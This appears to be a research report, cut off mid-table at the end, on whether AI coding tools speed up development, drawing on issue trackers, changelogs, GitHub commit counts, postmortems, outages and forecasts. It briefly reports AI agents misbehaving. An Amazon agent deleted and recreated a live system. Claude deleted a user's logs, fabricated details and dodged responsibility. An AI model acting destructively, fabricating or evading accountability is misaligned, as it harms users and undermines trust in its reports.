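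METR tested six AI models on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Contestants had already made the training 33 times faster in 82 steps. Each further 1% took people roughly 16 hours, most of it spent on ideas that failed, according to The Decoder. METR gave the models the optimised code and up to $10,000 each, but they made only small contributions. In a similar test by Anthropic, Mythos Preview achieved a 52-fold speed-up. The difference suggests that agents gain much less on code that people have already tuned.

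Developers could replace much of this guesswork with measurements. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that companies survey their managers about how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both. If doubling both would help far more than the two separate gains combined, researchers and computing power are complements.

Anthropic may soon have a more direct test. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) quotes a follow-up essay in which Amodei promised that the company would keep each new frontier model out of capability research for 14 days after training. Häggström finds the promise absurdly small as a safety measure, but it could be useful as an experiment, because researchers will work with the old model for two weeks and then switch to the new one on a known date. Comparing their progress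 before and after several switches would give an estimate of how much a better model adds to research, which is the number Cunningham and colleagues most need.

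## What do public issue trackers and changelogs show?

Faster coding should show up in products before models, and coding agents are the easiest products for outsiders to watch. Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI each have a public issue tracker, where users report bugs and request features, and a changelog, which lists what changed in each version. Anyone can check these records, unlike the companies' internal figures, but they measure speed and quality only indirectly.

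### What each tool makes public

All three trackers are on GitHub, where each issue has a date, labels, comments and an open or closed status. If a tool's source code is also public, outsiders can read every commit, find the one that fixed a bug and see which version first included the fix.

*Engineering Pitfalls in AI Coding Tools* (Zhang, Dai and colleagues, 2026) describes the Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI repositories as open source. That is accurate for Codex and Gemini CLI but misleading for Claude Code, whose public repository doesn't contain the program's readable source. In June 2026 that repository consisted mainly of Shell scripts, and four pull requests had been merged in 30 days, according to Good First Issue's *Repository Issues*. Merges into Anthropic's main internal codebase rose from about 2,500 a day in May to more than 30,000 by September, according to GitLab's *Scaling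 Git for the agentic software factory* (2026). Almost none of that increase was visible in the public repository.

The repository contains the scripts Anthropic uses to manage the tracker, so outsiders can learn more about how the company closes bug reports than about how it fixes bugs.

### Claude Code's tracker in March 2026

The most detailed analysis is *Claude Code Issue Tracker* by the GitHub user azkore (2026), who asked the questions and had Claude gather the data and write the text. By 14 March 2026, about 13 months after it opened, the Claude Code repository had 32,769 issues. Of these, 5,978 were still open, including 3,554 labelled "bug". Over the previous four weeks, about 2,003 new issues had arrived each week, more than three times the weekly average since the repository opened.

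| Label on closed issues | Number | Share of all closures |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicate | 10,069 | 38% |
| Autoclose | 5,502 | 21% |
| Stale | 3,147 | 12% |
| Invalid | 918 | 3% |

AI Productivity's *Claude Code's 32K Issue Tracker Tells a Story Anthropic Probably Doesn't Love* (2026) gives slightly different figures for the same analysis, with 2,186 new issues a week, 37.5% of closures marked as duplicates and 11.6% as stale. It probably used an earlier version of azkore's text, which azkore kept editing until the end of March. It also suggests that a person may have dealt with the remaining 51% of closures, but that share is too high because it leaves out the "autoclose" and "invalid" labels. Counting those, azkore estimates that bots closed up to 71%, which leaves 29% for people. The 71% may be a little high, since some users close their own reports after a bot labels them invalid.

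One Claude model compares each new issue with older ones and posts a list of possible duplicates. A script closes the issue three days later unless the reporter objects with a thumbs-down. Another Claude model adds labels but doesn't comment. Another script marks issues as stale after 14 days without activity and closes them 14 days after that. It skips issues with at least ten thumbs-up. A script locks each issue a week after it closes to prevent further comments.

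These rules can create a loop. A user whose bug persists can't comment on the locked issue, so she files a new one, and the bot closes it as a duplicate of the locked one. Each round adds one issue and one closure to the totals without changing the program. azkore doesn't estimate how often this happens.

The closing script also had a bug. According to a commit message copied on GitCode, a Chinese code-hosting site, the script closed issues on schedule even when users had replied to its warning. The commit fixed this, but some of the issues it had already closed as "stale" must have been active complaints.

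azkore's main example is a bug that made renamed sessions lose their names in the menu for resuming earlier work. Users reported it from 8 January, and one posted a detailed diagnosis on 6 February. By mid-March, users had filed at least 12 related issues with over 70 comments, and no known Anthropic employee had replied on any of them. One engineer did answer on a broader issue, promising to raise the reports with the team. The example shows that Anthropic's bots can close reports of a bug that still exists. But azkore picked a bug that had gone badly, so it says little about how Anthropic handles a typical one.

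### Harness bugs and model bugs

Zhang and colleagues read the reports instead of just counting them. They collected issues labelled as bugs and closed by 12 December 2025, then removed duplicates, tests, user errors and reports about obsolete versions.

| Tool | All issues | Closed issues labelled as bugs | Left after manual checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 14,804 | 3,536 | 2,343 |
| Codex | 3,883 | 1,897 | 1,192 |
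| Gemini CLI | 7,988 | 618 | 329 |

The raw count of closed bug reports was 57% higher than the number of distinct, genuine bugs. The table can't be used to rank the tools, because closed bug reports make up 49% of Codex's issues but only 8% of Gemini CLI's, and that gap probably has more to do with how each team labels and closes issues than with how well its program works.

Two of the researchers did the checks independently and agreed closely (0.82 on a scale that corrects for chance, where 1 is perfect agreement). The team then drew its categories from 200 issues per tool and applied them to the rest. About 67% of the 3,864 bugs stopped a feature from working properly, 18% made the tool awkward or confusing to use, and under 2% concerned security. The table shows the causes.

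| Root cause | Claude Code | Codex | Gemini CLI | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Connections to APIs and other services | 21% | 24% | 15% | 21% |
| Configuration and setup | 19% | 11% | 12% | 16% |
| User interface | 10% | 11% | 19% | 11% |
| Operating system or terminal | 10% | 11% | 13% | 10% |
| AI logic and behaviour | 7% | 15% | 13% | 10% |
| Everything else | 34% | 27% | 28% | 31% |

The 10% for AI behaviour covers cases where a model ignored instructions, gave wrong output or invented a feature. It also includes 80 bugs where the tool misidentified the user's model or subscription. These seem more like faults in the harness, and without them the model's share is about 8%.

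The model causes more trouble for users than that 10% suggests, because the researchers mostly didn't count an ordinary wrong answer as a bug. The other 90% includes problems with users' networks and the companies' servers, as well as with the harness. Still, most of these bugs were in ordinary software, which agents can help write and repair without any change to the model. A rise or fall in the number of reports is therefore weak evidence about the models.

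The study can't show whether faster coding made bugs more common, because it doesn't break bugs down by date. It also ends before much of the growth in Claude Code's tracker. If the study's total of 14,804 and azkore's 32,769 count the same thing, more than half of the issues by March had arrived in the previous three months. The researchers also studied only closed issues, expecting these to contain enough discussion to confirm the bug, but a closed issue in Claude Code's tracker may just be one that nobody answered.

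### A new version every day

azkore's timeline also shows how quickly Claude Code's version number was rising. Versions 2.1.53 and 2.1.55 came out about three hours apart on 23 February 2026. Users were discussing 2.1.62 by 2 March and 2.1.72 by 11 March. The number rose by 7 in the first seven days and by 10 in the next nine, or about one a day throughout. Developers sometimes skip numbers, so there may have been fewer public releases than that.

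Daily updates are far more frequent than a new flagship model every two months, as one would expect if training and testing slow model releases. But 16 days are too few to show an acceleration, and frequent updates don't require AI. Many web companies updated their sites several times a day before language models could write useful code.

Comparing Claude Code's release pace with that of Codex or Gemini CLI would require counting releases the same way for all three. A team that publishes an automatic test build every night and a stable version once a week releases about 30 versions a month if test builds count, but only about four if they don't. A fair comparison would count only stable versions released over the same months and exclude those that merely repair the previous day's release.

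Changelogs are also incomplete. A user reported that version 2.1.53 had fixed missing session names and that the problem returned in 2.1.55, but the changelog for 2.1.55 listed only a fix for a Windows error. Developers list the changes they meant to make, and side effects become known only when somebody reports them. A company can also change the model or its servers without releasing a new version of the program.

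### Why a growing backlog can be good news

An issue tracker fills up as a product gains users, even if the product is improving. Suppose a coding tool has 3,000 open issues at the start of January.

| | January | June |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 100,000 | 300,000 |
| New reports in the month | 2,000 | 4,500 |
| Reports per 1,000 users | 20 | 15 |
| Reports closed in the month | 1,500 | 4,000 |
| Open issues at the end of the month | 3,500 | 6,000 |

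If the backlog grows by 500 reports every month, it doubles to 6,000 by the end of June. Yet each user reports 25% fewer problems than in January, and the team closes 89 reports for every 100 it receives, up from 75. Taken alone, the doubled backlog would give the wrong impression of both the tool and the team.

Anthropic doesn't publish the user numbers needed to repeat this calculation for Claude Code. The repository's stars, which GitHub users click to bookmark a project, rose 59% in three months, from 77,748 in mid-March to 123,634 in mid-June, though many users never star a tool and some people who star it don't use it. An undated listing, Good First Issue's *claude code*, shows issue numbers as high as 104,818. The number of issues was lower than that because GitHub numbers issues and pull requests in a single series, as daniel.haxx.se's *20,000 issues on GitHub* points out. At most,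 the total had a little more than tripled since March.

Dividing reports by users doesn't account for how much each person uses the tool. Someone who runs four agents all day will meet more bugs than someone who asks one question a week, so reports per hour of use would be a better measure. Reports per user can also fall because people stop filing them. AI Productivity suggests that this happens once a bot has closed a report they spent 20 minutes writing.

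Agents have also made reports easier to write. Hernanz (2026), in *How we closed 1,500 GitHub issues in one month*, says the team behind Next.js, a popular web framework, has far more reports to review as a result. Next.js gets about 36 new reports a week. Claude Code was getting over 50 times as many in March, and everyone who uses it has an agent that can write them. Longer reports aren't always more helpful. Willison, in *15 posts tagged “github-issues”*, quotes a complaint about reports that an AI has reworded, with confident but usually wrong guesses about the cause.

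The size of a backlog also depends on the closing policy. The forum thread *CPython has 7,154 open issues* describes a larger backlog for the main version of Python than Claude Code had in March. About 2,200 of those CPython issues had gone untouched since the project moved to its current tracker. Claude Code's scripts would have closed most of those 2,200 within a month, shrinking the backlog without fixing any bugs.

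### Better measures

Tracking individual bugs would give a better picture of quality than totals do. One useful measure is the time from the first report of a confirmed bug to the first version that fixes it. The issue's closing date is a poor substitute for the date of the fix, because a duplicate that a bot closes after three days would count as a three-day fix. The bug involving missing session names had gone at least 65 days without a lasting fix by 14 March.

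Measures of how fast a team fixes bugs should also count bugs that are still open. If a team fixes six of ten bugs within a week and leaves four open for three months, its average fix time looks excellent because the average leaves out those four. The share of confirmed bugs that the team fixes within, say, 30 days is a less misleading measure.

Another measure is how often a supposedly fixed bug comes back. On many projects, people reopen the old issue when this happens. But Claude Code's tracker locks issues a week after they close, so users often have to file a new one, and a count of reopened issues would understate how often bugs return. A more accurate count would require matching new reports with old ones, by hand or with a model.

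Regressions per release is the most direct test of whether speed harms quality, but it favours teams that release often. A tool with daily updates and seven regressions a week has one regression per release, while a tool with weekly updates and five regressions a week has five per release, even though its users get fewer new problems each week. Reporting regressions per week as well would avoid this bias.

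Outsiders could calculate all of these for Codex and Gemini CLI by linking each reported issue to the commits that fixed it. For Claude Code, they have to rely on the changelog and on users who test each version, unless Anthropic publishes its own figures.

### Commits across GitHub

Some people cite the total number of commits on GitHub as evidence that AI has sped up software development. In April 2026 Kyle Daigle, GitHub's chief operating officer, wrote that GitHub had 1 billion commits in 2025 and was now getting 275 million a week, a pace of 14 billion a year. Willison (2026) quotes the post, and Daring Fireball reported it under the headline *Commits on GitHub Are Up 14× Year-Over-Year* (2026).

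The fourteenfold rise is almost certainly a counting error. GitHub's annual report, *Octoverse* (2025), put the year's total at nearly 1 billion, but the next edition (2026) gives 12.9 billion for the same year, as the table in Under30CEO's *Agentic Coding Boom* (2026) shows.

| Year in the 2026 report | Commits | Merged pull requests |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 10.0 billion | 402 million |
| 2025 | 12.9 billion | 538 million |
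| 2026 (to 30 September) | 34.3 billion | 1.3 billion |

The new series covers public and private repositories, according to Xataka's *GitHub ha tenido que hacer algo a gran escala* (2026), so the old figure of 986 million was evidently a narrower count. Another GitHub post, *What 986 million code pushes say about the developer workflow in 2025*, calls that figure "pushes" in its title and "commits" in its text. A push uploads one or more commits, but this inconsistency can't explain the gap, because the 2026 report gives 6.7 billion pushes for 2025. Daigle's 275 million commits a week was only about 11% above the previous year's weekly average, based on 12.9 billion commits.

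GitHub recorded 1.4 billion commits in April 2026, 2.9 billion in August and 7.4 billion in September, according to Tom's Hardware's *GitHub says massive influx of AI-generated code required extra 4 million CPU* (2026). September accounted for more than a fifth of the year's total. Over the year, commits rose 2.7-fold and merged pull requests 2.4-fold. The pull request figures are more reliable than the commit figures because the two editions nearly agree on them. The 2025 edition reported 43.2 million merges a month, or about 518 million a year, compared with 538 million in the newer series.

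Even a correct count of commits is a poor measure of how much useful software people produce. As Xataka notes, commits vary greatly in size, and an agent may commit many times while making one improvement. Commits more than doubled between August and September, but the amount of useful software probably did not. @IT's *「Pythonは今年も2位」 いま人とAIが“最も使える”言語とは* (2026), a Japanese summary of the report, adds that about 55% of commits since June came from new repositories. Many of those repositories may be experiments that nobody else will use.

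GitLab, a rival platform that sells mainly to businesses, has grown much more slowly than GitHub. Its customers' pushes rose by 50% over the past year. *AI coding boom puts pressure on infrastructure as platforms expand capacity* (Kumari, 2026) reports that pushes on GitHub were 4.9 times as high in September as a year earlier. The periods don't match exactly, but the gap suggests that established companies account for only part of GitHub's surge. Frontier developers' own work may hardly appear in that surge, since Anthropic, for example, has built its own system, Scion, to handle merges to its internal codebase.

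## Has fast shipping made the developers' products worse?

Issue trackers record complaints but rarely their causes, so outsiders depend on postmortems, in which a company explains what failed and how it fixed it. The most detailed postmortem about a coding agent is Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published on 23 April 2026 after about two months of complaints that Claude Code had got worse. Anthropic traced the decline to three changes in the harness. It found nothing wrong with the models, and customers who used them through the API were unaffected.

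### Three changes to Claude Code

In the first change, Anthropic deliberately traded some quality for speed. In February, Claude Code ran Opus 4.6 at high "effort", a setting that controls how long the model reasons before it answers. Sometimes it reasoned for so long that the program seemed to have frozen. In Anthropic's tests, medium effort gave slightly worse results with much shorter waits, so the company made medium the default on 4 March. Users soon complained that Claude Code seemed less intelligent. Anthropic made the setting easier to see and change, but most people stayed on medium, so it restored high effort on 7 April. Anthropic had known about the loss of quality from its tests but misjudged how much its customers would mind.

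The second change contained a bug. On 26 March, Anthropic tried to make it cheaper and faster to return to a session after more than an hour away. Claude normally keeps its earlier reasoning in the conversation, so it can see why it made each edit. Claude Code was supposed to clear the old reasoning once and then go back to keeping everything. Instead, it cleared all but the latest block on every turn for the rest of the session. Claude had less and less memory of why it had made its choices, so it became forgetful and repeated itself. The deletions also prevented Claude Code from reusing text it had already processed, which Anthropic believes is why some people hit their usage limits early.

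This bug got past human and automated code review, several kinds of automated test, and employees who used Claude Code themselves. It appeared only in sessions that had been idle for an hour, and two unrelated experiments made it hard to reproduce. Anthropic took over a week to find the cause and fixed the bug on 10 April, after 15 days. Some heavy users constantly return to idle sessions, though Anthropic calls them a corner case. Willison (2026) counted 11 open on his computer and estimated that he spends more time in old sessions than in new ones.

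The third change was an instruction in the system prompt, the standing text that Claude Code sends to the model. Opus 4.7 tends to be wordy, so on its release day, 16 April, Anthropic told Claude to write at most 25 words between actions and usually at most 100 in a final answer. Several weeks of internal testing had shown no harm. Anthropic then ran a broader set of tests, removing lines of the prompt to see what each one did. One test showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic withdrew the instruction on 20 April.

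At least one of these faults was active on 41 of the 47 days from 4 March to 20 April. They affected different people at different times, so the complaints looked like ordinary variation at first. Anthropic has since promised that more of its staff will use the same version as customers, and that it will test every system prompt change on each model. Changes that might make Claude less capable will go through a trial period and a gradual rollout. Those precautions take time, so Anthropic evidently thinks it was releasing some changes too readily.

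### The complaint from AMD

Much of the pressure on Anthropic came from an analysis that Stella Laurenzo, an AI director at the chip company AMD, posted on GitHub. It covered over 6,800 coding sessions and nearly 18,000 blocks of reasoning, TechRadar reports. Her team used a script to flag when Claude gave up early, dodged responsibility or asked for unnecessary permission. The script flagged nothing in early March, but later it flagged about ten cases a day.

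*Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows* (benvanik, 2026) uses the same session data. Claude wrote it from the logs of a programmer named Ben Vanik, and the analysis linked the decline to a February update that hid Claude's reasoning from users. Vanik says that Claude had deleted his January logs, which held much of his work from before the decline, so the comparison has limited data from that period.

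Boris Cherny, the creator of Claude Code, replied on the forum Hacker News as bcherny. He said the update hid the reasoning on screen without reducing it, and that a Claude model reading saved transcripts might mistake hidden reasoning for missing reasoning. But he named two other changes that could have reduced it: the medium default and "adaptive thinking", which arrived with Opus 4.6 in February and lets the model decide how long to reason.

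The postmortem confirmed that Claude Code had got worse, but it doesn't explain the whole complaint. According to the analysis, reasoning had dropped by about 67% by late February, before any of the three faults Anthropic identified began. Vanik wrote that he had been using maximum effort, so the new default shouldn't have affected him, and the word limits came after his complaint. That leaves only the idle-session bug, which began on 26 March.

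Adaptive thinking may explain some of the rest. In a later reply, bcherny examined five sessions from another user and found that every request was set to high effort, but Claude had done no reasoning on the turns where it made things up, such as the version number of a payment service. Its answers were correct where it had reasoned at length. Five sessions from one user are a small sample, but the postmortem doesn't mention this problem.

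### Earlier faults at Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic had a similar episode the year before. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes faults in the systems that run its models. From 5 August 2025, 0.8% of requests to Sonnet 4 went to servers meant for much longer inputs. On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic spread its traffic increased that share, which reached 16% in the worst hour. About 30% of the people using Claude Code in that period had at least one message sent to the wrong servers.

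On 25 August, a configuration mistake on servers with Google's TPU chips began putting Thai or Chinese characters into some English answers. The third fault traced back to December 2024, when Anthropic's engineers added a workaround for TPU software that occasionally dropped the most likely next word. In August they fixed what they believed was the cause and removed the workaround, which exposed a deeper bug in the compiler, the program that translates code into instructions for the chip.

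Anthropic's tests missed these faults partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. The company promised more sensitive tests and continuous checks on its live systems. Seven months later, its tests again failed to reproduce the problems users reported, perhaps because the new faults were in the harness and some appeared only under unusual conditions.

OpenAI reached a vaguer conclusion about complaints that Codex had declined. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine*, published on 31 October 2025, attributed them to several small faults and gradual shifts in behaviour, some of which new features had encouraged. It found no single large fault. OpenAI removed over 60 feature flags (switches that turn parts of a program on or off) and retired some older hardware, according to Apidog's *Is CodeX Getting Dumber?*.

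At least one fault survived that investigation. Fitch's *Ghost in the Codex Machine* describes a security change that OpenAI merged on 30 September 2025 and released the next day. It altered the environment variables that Codex passed to the programs it launched, so those programs could behave differently than in the user's own terminal. Codex gave no obvious error message, and the problem appeared only in release versions and on certain set-ups. Fitch reported the cause on 8 January 2026, 99 days after the release, and OpenAI had a fix the next day. This is Fitch's own account, though he links to OpenAI's public records.

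Some regressions do come from the models. In April 2026 a Google engineer noticed that Codex kept inserting the word "goblin" into code comments and variable names. According to *The Goblin Incident* (Vaughan, 2026), OpenAI traced this to a chain of failures in reinforcement learning that had affected every model from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.5. The inserted word does little damage, but a more harmful fault in the same training could have spread through just as many releases.

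### Speed, AI-written code or scarce chips?

| Fault | Active for | Why it got through | Best-supported cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, medium effort | 34 days | Anthropic accepted a small measured loss | Product decision |
| Claude Code, lost reasoning | 15 days | Only idle sessions triggered it | Programming error |
| Claude Code, word limits | 4 days | The first tests were too narrow | Tuning for a new model |
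| Claude servers, wrong routing | 42 days | It affected few requests at first | Routing error |
| Claude servers, stray characters | 8 days | Tests didn't look for them | Configuration error |
| Claude servers, compiler bug | 9 to 17 days | An old workaround had hidden it | Bug in the chip's compiler |
| Codex, altered settings | 100 days | It was silent and depended on the set-up | Side effect of a security change |

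Narrow testing explains these faults better than haste does. Anthropic tested the word limits for weeks, and the lost-reasoning bug passed more checks than many companies would have run. Frequent model releases did contribute to the word limits, because each model behaves a little differently and Anthropic retunes the harness before every launch. A company that releases more models has to retune more often, and it risks breaking something each time.

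Neither company says whether AI wrote the faulty code. AI probably wrote the code behind the lost-reasoning bug, since Cherny had reported months earlier that Claude wrote every line he contributed to Claude Code. That alone wouldn't make AI the cause, because if Claude writes 80% of the code and makes errors at the same rate as a person, about 80% of the bugs will be in Claude's code. To show that AI made bugs more common, a company would have to compare defect rates for AI-written and human-written changes of similar difficulty.

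Alternatively, an agent's own action may have caused the failure, as happened at Amazon in December 2025. Engineers let the coding agent Kiro make changes to a live system, and it deleted and recreated the environment. A tool that customers use to calculate costs was unavailable for 13 hours, according to a *Financial Times* story quoted in *Are AI agents actually slowing us down?* (Orosz, 2026). Amazon's retail division also had outages involving AI-assisted changes, and it began requiring senior engineers to approve such changes by less experienced colleagues. None of the postmortems from Anthropic and OpenAI describes a failure caused by an agent's own action.

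Scarce computing power is harder to rule out as a cause. Fortune (2026) reported on 14 April that users and some competitors had accused Anthropic of deliberately making Claude worse to save capacity, which the company denied. The lost-reasoning bug is poor evidence for the accusation, because it made requests take more computing power to process. But all three changes to Claude Code were meant to reduce the amount of text that Claude processed or produced. Anthropic said the changes were meant to shorten waits and lower costs for users, and both goals become more pressing when chips are scarce.

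There were other signs of a capacity shortage. Fortune (2026) noted ten days later that Anthropic had announced fewer multibillion-dollar data-centre deals than rivals such as OpenAI, and had briefly shown some people a pricing page on which the $20-a-month plan didn't include Claude Code. Capacity may therefore have influenced what Anthropic chose to change, even if it never set out to make Claude worse. Internal records of why it prioritised these changes would show whether it did.

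### Outages

A product can also fail by being unavailable. The table shows the uptime percentages on the companies' status pages, taken from OpenAI (2025), OpenAI (2026), and the June and August versions of Anthropic's page, Anthropic (2026) and Anthropic (2026).

| Developer and period | Chat app | API | Coding agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 90 days to 14 February 2025 | 99.31% | 99.55% | – |
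| OpenAI, December 2025 to March 2026 | 99.91% | 99.99% | 100% |
| Anthropic, 90 days to 10 June 2026 | 98.82% | 99.17% | 99.02% |
| Anthropic, 90 days to 26 August 2026 | 99.36% | 99.46% | 99.38% |

For Anthropic's chat app, 98.82% uptime means over 25 hours of disruption in 90 days, and 99.36% means about 14 hours. Anthropic's API had roughly 99.05% uptime in the 90 days to late April. The Uptime Institute (2026), which studies data centres, considers that substandard for business software.

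The gap between the companies may be smaller than it looks. OpenAI averages its figures over all models, customer tiers and types of error, so a failure that hits only one model hardly lowers them. Runtime's *Anthropic is still struggling with Claude reliability*, written in March, put ChatGPT's availability over the previous quarter at barely 99%, well below OpenAI's own figure of 99.91%. Pingoru's *OpenAI Outage History* (2026), which counts the incidents OpenAI posts, found that at least one incident was open during half of all hours in June, though many of the incidents were presumably minor.

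User reports show the same trend as the status pages. Ookla, a company that measures internet services, counted the days on which an AI service had more than ten times its median number of problem reports. Across four services, there were six such days in the first quarter of 2025 and 51 in the first quarter of 2026, according to ICTbusiness' *AI Platform Outages Surge as Adoption Grows*. Claude had 39 of the 51, and ChatGPT had two. Claude's count is probably inflated, because it had almost no reports in early 2025. If those months lowered its median, a moderately bad day in 2026 would easily pass the threshold. ChatGPT's typical number of daily reports fell by almost half between April 2025 and April 2026.

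Anthropic rarely says what caused a failure, so it is hard to tell whether demand or a change was responsible. Its status page lists 27 resolved incidents between 27 May and 9 June 2026 without explaining any of them. These are some of the failures it has explained.

| Date | What failed | Stated cause | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 October 2025 | All main Claude services, for about 2.5 hours | A supplier's error exposed a problem in Anthropic's systems | Supplier |
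| March 2026 | Claude.ai and new logins | Routine database maintenance | Change |
| 26–27 March 2026 | Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 | Slow network in the cloud infrastructure | Infrastructure |
| 10 November 2026 | Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, for four minutes | Overload | Demand |
| 12–13 November 2026 | Microsoft 365 and Outlook tools, for about 25 hours | Failure at Microsoft | Supplier |

The first entry comes from Anthropic's *Claude.ai, Claude Code, API, and console are experiencing degraded service*, the second from Runtime, and the last two from the November version of the status page (Anthropic (2026)). Of the five, only one is clearly a case of a failed change and only one of too much demand.

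Anthropic's staff nevertheless see demand as the main problem. In timpera (2026), *Claude loses its >99% uptime in Q1 2026*, a Hacker News thread, one of the company's reliability engineers explained the network fault and blamed "unprecedented growth" for the general trend. He wrote that engineers would normally have time to rebuild a system before more traffic arrived, but Anthropic sometimes had to do it while customers were using the system. In such cases demand and change are both to blame, because growth forces a risky change. Press reports also mostly point to capacity. The Decoder's *The AI industry is running out of compute* cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that attributes frequent outages at leading providers to the rapid growth of AI agents.

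The volume of new code is unlikely to have been the main cause of Anthropic's outages in the spring. Merges into its main codebase rose about twelvefold from May to September, yet the availability of its services improved between June and August. More computing power is a likely explanation for the improvement. Better testing could also have helped, so the improvement doesn't prove that the extra code was harmless.

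New models don't seem to explain OpenAI's incidents either. By Pingoru's count, OpenAI posted an average of 35 incidents a month in April, July and September 2026, when it released GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra, and 32 a month in May, June, August and October, when it released no new main model. October had the most, with 43. The timing of each failure would be better evidence. A failure that begins minutes after an update and ends when engineers reverse it is probably due to the update, while failures caused by overload should coincide with daily peaks in traffic.

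### The case for shipping quickly

A company that updates its product every day can also fix it every day. Small updates make faults easier to locate because each contains fewer changes. If a fault entered in one of the last 16 daily versions, an engineer can find which one in four tests by halving the range each time. With one large quarterly release, she would have to search three months of changes, and customers might wait another three months for the fix.

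Orosz gives an example of fast development causing a bug and then getting it fixed quickly. In March 2026 the claude.ai website was deleting the first words that paying customers typed, because the text box reset itself when the page finished loading. Nobody at Anthropic seemed to have noticed, although it happened on every visit. The bug was gone three days after Orosz complained publicly. He thinks Anthropic puts speed ahead of polish and that this makes commercial sense. Customers may well prefer a rough product now to a smoother one months later. Anthropic built Claude Cowork, an agent for office work, in ten days, while Microsoft took two or three months to launch its competing product.

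But daily updates help only once somebody has noticed the fault and can reproduce it. The altered settings in Codex lasted 100 days, although the repair took only one, and Anthropic spent over a week finding the lost-reasoning bug. Overlapping changes also make faults harder to find, as both of Anthropic's postmortems show. Fast repair therefore helps most with obvious faults, such as a text box that deletes what people type, and least with a gradual loss of quality.

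Anthropic also argues in *When AI builds itself* that its AI-written code is no longer worse than human code. It says many of its staff thought Claude's code was worse in late 2025 but considered it roughly equal by mid-2026, and it expects Claude's code to be better within a year. This is the opinion of people who use and sell the tool, and Anthropic acknowledges that they don't all agree. It reports firmer evidence that the code works, since staff have had to correct Claude or take over from it less and less often. It takes longer to find out whether other engineers can easily understand and extend that code, and studies of open-source projects give some reason for concern.

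Anthropic had Claude review past changes to its code and found that this automated review would have caught roughly a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on claude.ai before they reached users. That is a real gain, because all of these bugs had got past the company's existing checks. But the figure leaves out false alarms, which matter because a reviewer that objected to every change would catch every bug and still be useless. At September's rate of about 30,000 merges a day, even a 2% false alarm rate would produce 600 a day for a person or another agent to investigate.

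Removing a third of serious bugs in review also doesn't offset much growth in output. If bugs per change stay the same, more serious bugs reach users than before once output grows by more than half. A company that merges four times as many changes ends up with about 2.7 times as many serious bugs. The real increase should be smaller, because much of the extra code is for internal tools or minor jobs that can't bring down a website.

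Automated reviewers may catch a larger share of bugs as models improve. Anthropic gave the faulty change behind the lost-reasoning bug to Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and only Opus 4.7, when given access to the related code, found the bug. One bug is too few to establish a rate, and Anthropic already knew the change was faulty. The result does suggest that letting the automated reviewer read more of the surrounding code would help, and Anthropic is doing this.

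### Testing time

Outside evaluators can usually finish quick tests fast enough to keep up with releases. Epoch AI, for example, had scored Fable 5 within about three weeks of its release. But deeper investigations take longer than the gap between releases. METR's assessment of Anthropic took 78 days, and Anthropic released Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5 during that time and Fable 5.2 eleven days after the assessment ended.

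METR's findings were still current because Anthropic had let it study unreleased models. But METR was examining the company's rate of progress, and an investigation of one model's dangers could take more or less time. An evaluator without early access starts on release day. Since June, Anthropic has released a new Opus or Fable model every 33 days on average, so a 78-day study of one of them would probably end after two more had appeared. OpenAI has averaged 67 days between main models, so a study of the same length would probably end after one more had appeared.

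Early access may not give evaluators enough time either. OpenAI's partners got GPT-5.6 only 13 days before everyone else, and Mythos Preview's outside testers had time for only a limited number of experiments. As models manage longer tasks, evaluators also need longer tests, and someone has to write them and time skilled people doing them. METR's tasks were already almost too short for Mythos Preview. If the length of tasks that models can manage doubles every four months, the rate Anthropic gives, a new set of tasks four times as long would be useful for about eight months.

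The product may also change while an evaluator is testing it. In mid-March 2026, Opus 4.6 in Claude Code on default settings was a weaker product than the one Anthropic had launched in February under the same name. Someone testing the model through the API would have missed the decline. Anthropic published its explanation on 23 April, a week after releasing Opus 4.7. A customer who compared the two models in Claude Code that month could easily have credited the new one with improvements that came from repairs to the harness.

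## How do forecasters use these signs of speed?

To predict when AI will reach a milestone, forecasters choose a measure that has been growing, estimate how fast it grows, and decide what value would mean that AI has reached the milestone. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, publishes these steps in unusual detail. It is best known for *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI takes over more and more of its own development.

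The AI Futures Project's main milestone is the "automated coder", which its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines as the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. In that update, the group's director moved his median date for the milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028, meaning he thought it was as likely to arrive before mid-2028 as after.

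### From uplift to a date

The AI Futures Project calls the trends that set the date in its forecast "anchors". The forecast originally relied on METR's time horizons, and the project added two other anchors in August 2026.

| Anchor | What the forecasters extrapolate | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Time horizon | Length of coding task that models can complete | Nobody knows what length would make engineers dispensable, or whether any would |
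| Coding uplift | How many times faster engineers work with AI | The estimates come largely from staff surveys |
| Revenue | The leading developer's yearly revenue at a given ECI score | Revenue also depends on profit margins and on how many chips serve customers |

For the revenue anchor, the forecasters note that revenue has so far grown tenfold for every 15 ECI points. They expect Anthropic's tenfold yearly growth to slow soon, so they assume yearly growth of five- to sevenfold.

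Forecasters give uplift the most weight because the uplift an automated coder would bring is easier to estimate than its time horizon or revenue. An uplift of 1 means that AI makes no difference to speed, so they track the excess over 1 and assume that it doubles at regular intervals. Suppose a company's engineers work 1.5 times as fast with AI, an excess of 0.5. After one doubling, the excess is 1 and the uplift is 2. The next four doublings raise the uplift to 3, 5, 9 and 17. Each doubling increases the engineers' speed by a larger percentage, from about 33% in the first to almost 90% in the last.

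In August the director's median estimates were a present uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months, and an uplift of 20 for the automated coder. The excess then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes

log₂(19 / 1) ≈ 4.25 doublings

or about 21 months. Counting from August 2026, the automated coder arrives in May 2028. If each doubling takes ten months, it arrives in February 2030. The table changes one estimate at a time.

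| Estimate changed | New value | Automated coder arrives |
|---|---|---|
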